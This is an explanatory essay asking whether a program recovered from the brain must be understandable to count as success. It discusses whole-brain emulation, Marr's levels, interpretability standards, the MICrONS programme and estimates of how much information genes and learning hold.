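# Reverse engineering the brain to build human-level AI: must the working program be understandable to count as success?

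## What is recovered from a brain, and what it means to understand it

Reverse engineering the brain means trying to find out how a brain produces intelligent behaviour by measuring the finished organ and then building a model that works the same way. The MIT neuroscientist James DiCarlo (2018), in *To advance artificial intelligence, reverse-engineer the brain*, contrasts it with forward engineering, in which designers ignore the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, list reasons to want a model of the brain: scientific insight into perception and memory, a test bed for neurological and psychiatric treatments, and AI whose architecture resembles our own and might therefore be easier to align with human values. The human brain is also the only undisputed example of human-level general intelligence, which makes it an obvious starting point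 for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software with roughly the intellectual range of a person.

A model can work without anyone knowing how it works. Suppose a team studies the brain and derives from it a program that converses, plans and learns a new job about as well as a person does. The team can print out every number in the program's memory, but if asked how it solves a problem, they can only run it again and watch. *Synthetic Neuroscience*, a forum post by a writer with no formal training in the field, argues that a simulation of the brain down to the molecules would be sure to succeed, yet "the brain would still be a black box to us". The post proposes building simplified models and judging them by behaviour. If a model mouse fails to forage, navigate and learn as a mouse does, its builders have left out something important. The post adopts the motto "What I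 cannot create, I do not understand". This does not imply that people understand whatever they create, and the team in the example has created a program it does not understand.

Have they finished the job? That depends partly on what they took from the brain and partly on which kind of understanding they lack.

### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when the combined input is strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike. Neurons influence one another at junctions called synapses, which vary in strength. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*.

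An artificial neural network is software made of much simpler units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which plays the part of a synapse's strength, then adds up the products and passes on some function of the sum:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and f is a fixed rule such as "pass on the sum if it is positive, otherwise pass on zero". The weights usually start out random and get their values through training. The network produces an output, and the training code measures how far the output is from the target or how much reward it received. The code then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After many rounds, the weights hold whatever the network has learned, and no person chose any of them.

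Researchers who model real neurons can include more biology than this. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models ranging from simple "integrate-and-fire" units, which add up their input and spike at a threshold, to equations that track the opening and closing of ion channels in the cell membrane. Model synapses likewise range from fixed weights to rules that strengthen or weaken a connection according to its recent activity.

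### Three things a team might recover

One possible product is a copy of a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it matches the original's outputs by running the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A model that matches the outputs in any other way is only a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

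To build an emulation, researchers record the activity of the living brain, slice and image the dead tissue to trace its wiring, and fit equations for neurons and synapses to both sets of data. Copying the wiring also copies what the person had learned, so the emulation doesn't need to be trained. So far researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

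A team might instead try to recover the brain's learning algorithm, meaning the rules, architecture and objectives by which a brain changes with experience. Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, argues that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch". On this account, that part of the brain has billions or trillions of adjustable parameters, which start at random values and are then shaped by experience, so its early output is useless to the animal. Most researchers take the parameters to be synapse strengths, though Byrnes notes that this is controversial. The rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds hard-wired reactions, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and sends out the reward signals that steer learning. A squirrel's cortex and a human's may run similar algorithms but learn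 different things, since the squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and the human's might reward social standing.

The percentages and the exact division are Byrnes's own reading of the neuroscience, but the idea of a recoverable learning algorithm does not depend on them. If a team wrote such an algorithm down as code, they would have something like a newborn, which they would still have to train. The result would be the kind of AGI discussed in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the series that includes that essay. It would use principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's, but it would not be a copy of any particular person.

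The remaining option is to train an ordinary artificial network to imitate a brain. Mineault and colleagues call a network an "embodied digital twin" if it learns from recordings of neural activity and behaviour to predict what comes next, and then controls a simulated body in a virtual world. In an early case they cite, researchers trained a network to make a realistic virtual rat body copy the movements of real rats, and the activity inside the network was strikingly similar to activity in the real rats' motor-control circuits. Similar activity is a weaker match than a shared mechanism. A digital twin need not reproduce the brain's circuits, and it counts as a simulation under the definition above unless it runs the same chain of causes as the brain.

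These routes require different amounts of understanding at the start. A team that wants to write down the learning algorithm must understand how the brain learns. An emulation team needs to know how each type of neuron behaves and which neurons connect to which, but not what any circuit is for. A team that trains a digital twin can know even less if it has enough recordings. In every case, the finished system contains much learned content that nobody wrote, whether it came from tissue, from training or from a fit to data.

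### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr held that understanding an information-processing device completely requires explaining it at three levels. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*. Neuroscientists and AI researchers still use these levels.

Explaining a device at the computational level means saying what it does and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer pays for them in two separate piles. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer with the same money as before. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition, so they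 explain why it is the right operation.

The algorithmic level concerns how the sum is computed. The designer has to choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure for adding them. With ordinary numerals, the usual procedure adds the digits from right to left and carries. For items priced at 37 and 25, 7 plus 5 is 12, which gives a 2 and a carried 1. Then 3 plus 2 plus 1 is 6, so the total is 62. Binary or Roman numerals would need a different procedure for the same sum.

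The hardware level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In a modern till, these are wires and transistors. A child who adds on paper, column by column, may follow the same procedure with different parts.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that these are levels of analysis, not of organisation. They are three kinds of question about one device, so the hardware is not a component of the algorithm in the way a cell is a component of an organ. Marr thought the answers were only loosely connected. A technician with a perfect circuit diagram of the till could build a second one that gives correct totals without realising that it adds. An emulation team could likewise recover a working program from a brain without knowing what it computes. Marr urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from recordings of nerve cells before one has a clear idea of what the system needs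 to compute.

The right computational theory also does not determine the algorithm. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two procedures for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain uses something close to the second procedure and not the first, but their theory of what the brain computes stayed the same. Such experiments can distinguish two algorithms because each fails differently when it has too little information.

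Mineault and colleagues apply the scheme to current projects, placing detailed biophysical simulation at the hardware level and digital twins across the hardware and algorithmic levels. Attempts to infer the brain's objectives belong at the computational level. A recovered learning algorithm, in the sense used here, would explain only how the system learns, at the computational and algorithmic levels.

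Marr's remarks on numerals also help explain how someone can read all of a program and still understand very little of it. Writing a number as 37 shows how it breaks down into tens and units, while writing it in binary as 100101 shows its powers of two. Every notation makes some facts plain and obscures others, which may then be hard to recover. The weights of a trained network contain everything the network uses, but they make plain almost nothing that a person would want to know. Such a system is opaque in the sense that nobody can say what the numbers mean, even though anyone with access can read them all.

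### Interpretable in which part, and to whom

Part of a system is interpretable, as opposed to opaque, if people can explain what it does in terms they understand and can use that explanation to predict or change how the system behaves. People who argue about whether a program is interpretable often have different parts of it in mind.

People who want the program to be understandable may mean that its source code should be readable. Engineers can read the code of a learning algorithm line by line and say exactly how a given error will change a given weight. The equations of an emulation are readable in the same way. But neither the code nor the equations show what the system has learned. If a trained program can name the capital of France, the training code doesn't show where that fact is stored or what else depends on it. Finding that out requires interpreting the learned content. A more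 modest request is for an explanation of a single decision. An investigator can often make progress on this by changing one input at a time until the answer changes, and can learn what decided that case while knowing little about how the program would handle the next one.

Readable code does not make a program predictable to someone who sees only its behaviour. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number. He could have worked out any reply himself from the program's text.

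Whether a program counts as understandable also depends on who must understand it. If an unaided person must be able to follow every step, hardly any large system qualifies, and people do not normally require this. Marr gives the example of gas in a bottle, which physicists explain by temperature, pressure and density rather than by an equation for each particle. They consider the explanation successful if it is consistent with the particle-level account. A looser standard allows specialists to use tools, such as software that searches a trained network for the features it represents and traces how one leads to another. A still looser standard allows people to rely on a second AI system's explanation of the program. They may be able to follow that explanation, but whether they understand the program depends on whether the explanation is true and lets them predict or alter what the program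 does. The second system may be opaque too.

So a team could truthfully report that its specialists understand the source code and can explain some individual decisions, but that nobody understands the learned content.

### The child machine and its teacher

Turing expected something like this. He wanted a machine that could do well in the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that a good player would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might write a billion in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He added that a faster method seemed desirable.

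Turing suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that a programmer could write something like it fairly easily. Experimenters would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

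Turing's plan for a child program closely resembles recovering a learning algorithm from a brain, except that he would have found the program by trial rather than by measuring brains. His answer to the apparent paradox of a machine that changes its own rules was that the child machine's rules stay fixed and learning changes only lesser, temporary ones.

Turing concluded from this that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. He thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine that grew from a well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher's position is the reverse of the outsider's with the Manchester program, where a few lines of simple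 code produced answers that no observer could foresee.

The strongest AI systems of 2026 fit this description, and nobody recovered them from a brain. Their developers train very large networks on text and other data, then refine them with feedback and rewards. Neuroscience did influence these systems, but only loosely. DiCarlo traces the 2012 breakthrough in machine vision to networks whose many layers followed what neuroscientists had found in the visual system, and which were then trained on millions of images. Most large language models use a later design, the transformer, which Mineault and colleagues class as a black box. They also name it as a natural basis for digital twins of the brain, so a program that imitated a brain in that way would be as opaque as present-day AI from the start.

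## Choosing the standard of success

A team that hopes to recover a program from a brain has to decide early what would count as success, because the choice determines which data it collects and which tests it runs. Suppose the brain is a mouse's, and the finished program controls a simulated mouse body in a maze with food at the end of one corridor. After about ten runs, the body goes straight to the food.

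The team could judge the program by its behaviour alone. It would then accept the program if the simulated mouse learns the maze about as fast as real mice do, takes similar wrong turns, and adjusts as quickly when someone moves the food. It would reject a program that found the food on the first run by reading the simulator's own map. But it would have to accept a program that works nothing like a mouse brain if the behaviour was right in every test.

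A team that wants a program's internal states and steps to correspond to those in the brain would reject that program. The team would accept a faithful copy of the mouse's neurons, even if nobody could explain how the copy finds the food.

If the team wants an explanation, the faithful copy succeeds only if somebody can say how it picks a turn, well enough to predict where the mouse would go if a corridor were closed. A much simpler program might serve this purpose better than the copy, even if it matched real mice only roughly.

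A more practical standard requires that people be able to repair, alter or rebuild the program. If the simulated mouse keeps running into the same dead end, the team should be able to find the cause and fix it without retraining the program. It should be able to make the mouse seek water instead of food without changing its sense of direction. At its strictest, the standard requires the team to be able to rewrite the program from scratch using only its own notes. An explanation that sounds convincing but gives no such control would fail. A technician who had learned by trial and error which settings fix which faults could repair the program but not rebuild it.

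### Emulation without explanation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argued that a team could copy a brain without being able to explain it. According to their roadmap, which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, the team would need a database of all the relevant low-level facts about the brain and a set of local update rules, which give the next state of each component from its present state and the signals reaching it. A computer would produce the behaviour by applying these rules repeatedly, so the team with the maze mouse would not need a theory of navigation.

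The argument depends on separating how a piece of cortex is built and responds from why it is built that way. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of neurons that fire in rhythm. These rhythms may help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If so, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythms even if its programmers don't know this theory.

A footnote in the roadmap makes the difference between simulation and emulation exact. Take a system whose state x changes at each step by a rule f, which also depends on the input I, and whose output O depends on the state:

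x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model of it has its own state X and its own rules F and G:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and a matching starting state. It is also an emulation if the rule F that updates the model's state is the same as the system's rule f, after pairing each state of the model with exactly one state of the system.

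A lamp with a push button shows the difference between simulation and emulation. Suppose the lamp's circuit counts every press and turns the light on when the total is odd. A second circuit keeps no count and just flips between on and off. It simulates the first because the same presses always produce the same light. But two presses and four presses leave the first circuit in different states and the second in the same state, so their states don't match one to one. A third circuit that kept the full count in Roman numerals would emulate the first.

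Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the strict definition fails for chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser test, in which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The simulated mouse could then turn left when the real mouse did not, as long as the real mouse might well have done so.

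The plan also assumes that details below some level can be ignored, much as a programmer can ignore the currents inside a chip. The roadmap calls this scale separation and says that whole brain emulation is infeasible without it. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lay between networks of spiking neurons and models that track chemical concentrations inside parts of cells. Coarser models take less computing power, but their builders must understand more, because they have to know what each larger part computes. A team that understands little can partly make up for this by simulating finer detail, if it can get the data and the computers.

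### The ladder of success

The roadmap arranges its success criteria as a ladder. The right-hand column applies them to the maze mouse.

| Level | What counts as success | What the mouse team would have |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all objects at some size scale, with their properties and interactions | A catalogue of neuron and synapse types and how each behaves |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain | Images of one mouse's entire brain |
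| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the brain has its entry | A wiring diagram with properties filled in for each cell |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species | A model that shows the brain activity of sleep and waking |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | A model that learns mazes as mice in general do |
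| 5. Individual emulation | Activity closer to that of one particular brain than to any other | A model that already knows the maze this mouse had learned |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a normal human job | A pet whose owner cannot tell it from the original |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's | A model that feels what the mouse would have felt |
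| 6c. Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original mind | The same mouse, still alive in software |

Sandberg and Bostrom count the first three entries as useful milestones but not as emulations. They mostly leave aside the three versions of level 6, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test.

No level requires anyone to understand the result. An emulation that conversed and learned new jobs as people do could reach level 4, and perhaps 6a, even if nobody understood how it worked. A recovered learning algorithm fits the levels less well. Once trained, it might do the job described at 6a, but it would not be a one-to-one model of any brain.

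According to the roadmap, however, researchers need some idea of what the brain is doing to decide which data matter and to test their models. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a real project to gain a broad grasp of many low-level processes but remain far from understanding intelligence.

### Can a team test what it does not understand?

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the Oxford workshop. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he agreed that nobody needs a total understanding of the brain to emulate it. But he complained that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with collecting structural data and left out system identification, the engineering term for finding the function that turns a component's inputs into its outputs when its insides are unknown. Koene also asked whether understanding something might simply mean having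 a good model of it. He thought biologists increasingly treated it that way, because their systems have so many parts. That may be fair for a single component, but a team could know the input-output function of every neuron in the mouse and still not know how the neurons work together to find the food.

In a later interview on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, Koene said he had once stressed that a team could get a working brain by scanning one in enough detail and putting the known mechanisms together. He now called this a bit naive, because it assumes that the team has collected the right data, converted them correctly into parameters and chosen the right model. Each of these assumptions needs testing. To check that a model works like a human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, researchers need a fairly good understanding of how a human hippocampus works. They have to make this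 check before they can ask whether the model is the hippocampus of a particular person. Koene still held that a team need not understand everything about that person, because it can combine a great deal of knowledge about human brains in general with the individual's data.

The maze mouse shows why the parts are harder to test than the whole. To test the whole simulated mouse, the team only has to check whether it reaches the food. The hippocampus on its own only receives and sends signals, so to test it the team must know which signals matter and what range is normal. If the team tests only the whole animal and it fails, they won't know which of its millions of components is wrong.

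Some checks need less theory. Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing reconstruction methods on "phantom datasets", which are virtual slices of artificial nerve tissue grown in software. Researchers know the tissue's exact wiring, so they can compare it with the reconstruction. This can reveal errors in tracing, but not whether the equations for real neurons are right. Researchers can also feed the same inputs to the model and to living tissue and compare the outputs, though they still have to decide which outputs to record. Koene made a similar point about an electronic chip in the 2014 interview. An engineer who wants to identify the chip's function records the voltages that stand for ones and zeros and ignores the heat, which requires already having some knowledge of what the chip is doing.

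Ordinary software is easy to run without such knowledge, but only because people already understand the processor. Someone with a compiled program that splits large numbers into their prime factors can run it immediately, even if working out its method from the machine code would take months. This limits the analogy with the brain, because nobody understands neurons as well as people understand processors. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose a microprocessor as a test case for the methods of neuroscience partly because people understand such chips at every level.

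Suppose the factoring program runs only on an undocumented chip, and engineers have to write a software copy of the chip from measurements. They miss a quirk in one rarely used instruction, so the program occasionally gives wrong factors. Engineers who know what the program is for can catch the error by multiplying the factors together, but those who don't may never notice it. Finding the faulty instruction would probably also require knowing what some of the intermediate results should be.

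So Koene's objection still holds despite the analogy. Validation requires knowing what the system should do, and tracing a fault usually requires knowing something about how the system does it. Partial understanding is therefore useful for building an emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom had partly conceded. But this does not show that a finished emulation has failed if it passes every test and nobody can explain it.

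### Performance as a measure of understanding

The forum post *Synthetic Neuroscience* treats performance as evidence of understanding. It proposes comparing a model with the real animal, for example on how long each takes to learn to walk and how each behaves in a new place. The builders would revise the model mouse until it does about as well as a real one, then move on to a more complex animal. A model chimpanzee would also have to use tools.

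The author considers this a way to avoid the endless task of understanding the brain completely, since builders only need to understand what matters for intelligence. The author admits that this is an engineer's kind of understanding. Builders might find that a network works only if 30 per cent of its neurons are of a certain type (an invented figure) and still know nothing about how such neurons behave in a living animal.

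If removing a feature ruins the model mouse's foraging and restoring it brings the foraging back, the builders have learned that the feature matters. But the post compares the search to artificial selection, which can produce a working design without anyone learning why it works. Animal breeders changed dogs and cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Passing the animal tests is good evidence that the builders have included the necessary ingredients, but weaker evidence that they know what each one does.

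One commenter on the post found even a small version hard to build. They tried to make a model of the worm *C. elegans* steer towards food using realistic neurons, and hoped to add memory of where the food had been. The steering worked poorly, and they never got to the memory. The commenter, who has little formal training in neuroscience, blamed gaps in what people know about individual neurons, synapse strengths and learning rules. This is one person's experience, but it is an example of the difficulty that worried Koene, because the failure did not show which gap was responsible.

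### Is prediction without understanding a success?

Philosophers of science disagree about the value of a model that predicts well but that nobody can understand. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) argues that neuroscientists now often have to give up understanding to gain accuracy. Chirimuuta uses a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. An oracle that always predicted correctly but gave no hint of how would fail this criterion.

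Her main example comes from brain-machine interfaces, in which electrodes record from the motor cortex and a program called a decoder uses the signals to move a cursor or a robotic arm. An influential decoder from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires according to the rule

firing rate = baseline + strength × cos(intended direction − preferred direction)

The decoder counts each neuron's firing as a vote for its preferred direction and adds up the votes, so it is easy to see that if the neurons that prefer left become more active, the cursor will move further left. Researchers now think two of the decoder's assumptions are wrong: that typical neurons follow the cosine rule, and that preferred directions are spread evenly. The decoder still remained in use for nearly three decades, partly because the user's brain compensates for some of the bias during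 live control. As decoders improved, they became harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that understanding often comes from simplifications that are not literally true, so the most accurate model may not be the one people learn most from.

She also cites a similar point from the theoretical neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli. If simulating a circuit were the only way to predict an animal's behaviour, they would hesitate to say that anyone understood how the brain produced it. By that criterion, the neuron-by-neuron copy of the maze mouse would not count as understanding.

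Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, is more willing to accept complicated models. She describes a dispute about networks trained to recognise natural sounds, which can predict activity in the auditory brain better than the best hand-designed model. Critics reply that scientists now have two things they do not understand, the brain and the network, instead of one. Thompson answers that whether a network is a black box depends on what one wants to know about it. She also separates how good an explanation is from how easy it is to understand. People can fully understand a false theory, and a model that confuses one generation may become clear to the next. If the true explanation of a brain function is complicated, a preference for simple theories could lead scientists away from it.

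Other philosophers ask whether the parts of a model correspond to the parts of the brain. David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes, at least partly, the mechanism that produces it. Otherwise, it only redescribes the phenomenon, however well it predicts. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) notes that this requirement may be too strict for current neuroscience, because it seems to call for a fairly direct match between parts. Cao and Yamins (2024) therefore proposed a looser version, in which a model may leave out detail if it keeps the features that cause the phenomenon. They argue that, by this standard, a deep network for recognising images explains the chain of visual areas that primates use to recognise objects.

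The neuron-by-neuron model of the mouse would meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement. Cao and Yamins might also accept a program that replaced thousands of neurons with one unit, if the causal steps stayed the same. A program that found the food by an entirely different method would fail both tests. Neither test depends on whether people can understand the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes ontic explanations, which concern what actually happens in a system, from epistemic ones, which make the system understandable or predictable to a person and may simplify it to do so. A copied brain could be an excellent source of ontic explanations without supplying any epistemic ones. Much of the disagreement between Chirimuuta and the defenders of network models is about which kind scientists should want most.

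Asking whether people can alter the system brings the two closer together. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* warns that a feeling of insight is unreliable, and proposes testing whether researchers can use their account of a mechanism to change its output from A to B. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise says that mechanistic explanations make control possible in a way that mere descriptions do not. Suppose the mouse team claims that a certain group of cells stores the location of the food. The team can test this by changing the activity of those cells and seeing whether the mouse runs to the predicted corridor. If this keeps working in new mazes, the account is probably true of the program, and people can evidently use it.

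### What MICrONS asked for and what it delivered

In January 2015 IARPA, the US government's research agency for the intelligence services, invited researchers to reverse-engineer part of a brain under a programme called Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS). The agency committed $100 million to it, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*.

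The call required teams to produce a program that worked, match its inner workings to the brain's and explain how the brain processes information. According to *New funding opportunity*, by the call's manager, Jacob Vogelstein, teams had to write machine-learning algorithms based on "mathematical abstractions" of how the cortex represents information, transforms it and learns. They also had to keep updating a theoretical framework of how the cortex processes one kind of sensory information, and use models of neural circuits to show that the brain and their software performed corresponding computations. Each of the three phases ended with a performance test, first on judging similarity, then on generalisation and classification, and finally on recognising things despite changes in their appearance. The long-term aims included learning from a single example, with "human-like proficiency" as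 the goal.

IARPA's *MICrONS* page reports modest results for the algorithms. In mid-2019 the programme demonstrated its first proof of concept, an algorithm informed by neuroscience that beat the state of the art. By the end of the programme, the teams had delivered pattern-recognition algorithms that coped better with noise in difficult visual scenes. These results are useful but much narrower than human-like proficiency.

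In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse while it watched videos. They then cut the same tissue, roughly a cubic millimetre, into almost 28,000 slices and imaged nearly all of them with electron microscopes. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. People still have to check the tracing. Axons, which carry a neuron's output, take the most work, and tracing one in full requires 100 to 1,000 corrections. By September 2024, people had proofread, to varying degrees, the axons of 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons the software had separated, or about 1.7 per cent.

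In the terms of the 2008 roadmap, this is a partial brain database, but it has also produced findings that people can put into words. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, studied whether neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and Bae and colleagues report that this "like-to-like" pattern holds across layers and visual areas. The other findings that Bae and colleagues summarise concern cell types, connections and what neurons respond to, and do not include a rule for how the cortex learns. Such a rule would be hard to get from these data alone, since learning changes synapses over time and the electron microscopes captured them at one moment.

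The programme also produced a model that predicts neural activity very well. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They kept the shared core of this network fixed and fitted the remaining parts to the MICrONS mouse. They scored the fitted model by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score about 1. The typical neuron scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained separately on each session. In tests on other mice, models with the shared core also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although the training had used only natural videos.

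Wang and colleagues built this model without having to find the cortex's algorithm. They present it as a step towards deciphering the algorithms of natural intelligence, a task they leave to larger models and richer data. The model clearly succeeds at predicting neural responses, but what it has learned needs explaining as much as what any other trained network has learned.

An opaque model can still help people understand the brain, because researchers can run experiments on it that would take too long in a live mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used this kind of model to study neurons that need a particular pattern in one part of their field of view but tolerate variation in another. A person can understand and test that description. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, such models let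 researchers screen more than a million images per neuron. The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions rest mainly on the models' predicted responses rather than direct experiments. They made errors less likely by restricting the analysis to neurons that the models predicted well and comparing results across models. But models trained on similar data can share a mistake, and researchers would need to show the chosen images to a live animal to rule that out.

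## Which part of the program has to be readable

A team might be able to explain how its recovered program learns long before it can explain what the program has learned. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that neuroscientists should focus on how the brain learns, at least for now, because what it has learned may be too complicated for anyone to understand.

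### Why the training code is easier

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define an artificial neural network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network's knowledge lies in millions of weights. Students can learn in an ordinary course how the code works, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt they understood how the trained weights tell a cat from a dog.

People who understand the code can also change the objective or the architecture and train a new network for a different problem. Someone who has only the finished weights, and doesn't know how they were trained, can do little except run the network on its original task. Lillicrap and Kording conclude from this that understanding a system in any useful sense has so far required a compact description of it.

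Some skills can be reduced to a short set of rules. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. If a game lasts 800 moves and each move offers 100 reasonable choices, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. A rule that eliminated half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Go players have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, mostly without success. However many rules a player has learned, the rules they haven't learned still contain a lot of useful information.

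People can play Go, recognise objects and do much else, so a program with the same range should be harder to compress than a program for any one of these tasks. Much of what people know also does not follow from any general principle. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. People have to learn these facts from the world, and a program that knows them has to store them somehow.

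Lillicrap and Kording see no reason why the same argument should not apply to brains, which also change with experience. They suggest that people who map neural wiring should study the large-scale layout and the recurring circuit patterns, which genes probably specify. The exact connections between individual neurons probably come from learning. A team studying the maze mouse would then look for the rule that changes its synapses when it finds food, not for its memory of one particular maze.

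Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, like Marr's example of describing a gas by its temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of experience going back to birth. They accept that a simplified model could help predict eye movements, for example, but they doubt that any compact model could do what a brain does in a world that itself has no compact description.

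They allow that researchers might one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test is that programmers should be able to use the language to write a strong Go player directly, without training it. This is close to the strictest standard of success described above, under which a team must be able to rebuild the program from its own notes.

### How much information is there?

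Lillicrap and Kording support their argument with a limit on what genes can specify. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, and each letter takes 2 bits to record, so a person inherits at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, through DNA. The part that describes the brain's learning algorithm should be much smaller, because DNA is highly redundant and most of the roughly 20,000 genes probably do not encode information for brains. They add that nobody knows how much information the non-coding stretches contribute.

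For learned content, they cite a rough calculation by Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. It measures learning as a reduction in uncertainty:

information learned = uncertainty before learning − uncertainty after learning

If a learner begins with eight equally likely possibilities and ends with one, they have learned 3 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that an adult English speaker knows 40,000 words and idioms. They picture each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions and estimate that locating it takes about 1 bit per dimension. This comes to 300 bits per word, or 12 million bits for all 40,000. The sounds of the words add about 400,000 bits, their relative frequencies about 80,000, and the basic speech sounds about 750.

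Syntax needs even less, about 700 bits. The middle word of a three-word sentence can group with the word before it or the word after it, so knowing the right grouping takes 1 bit. Mollica and Piantadosi applied this reasoning to 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. Their overall estimate is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.8 million to 40.8 million bits. It leaves out several kinds of knowledge, such as what people imply without saying.

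These figures do not show that people learn more than they inherit. The estimate for language is about 480 times smaller than the limit on the genome. Mollica and Piantadosi also cite Thomas Landauer's estimate, based on memory tests and similar evidence, that the whole of human memory holds around a billion bits, a sixth of the genome's limit. Lillicrap and Kording think people may know megabytes about each of some 30,000 kinds of object. At one megabyte each, this would come to 30 gigabytes, or 40 times the genome's limit, but they offer the figure only as a possibility. The 300 bits per word are meant to distinguish the meaning of "balloon" from other meanings, and would not record everything a person knows about balloons.

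Estimates based on synapses are much larger. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined pairs of synapses in a part of the rat brain involved in memory. In each pair, one neuron's output fibre connects twice to the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have experienced the same signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. Size is a good guide to strength, and in 17 pairs the two synapses were nearly identical in size. Sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range has room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, so each synapse could store about 4.7 bits (2⁴·⁷ ≈ 26).

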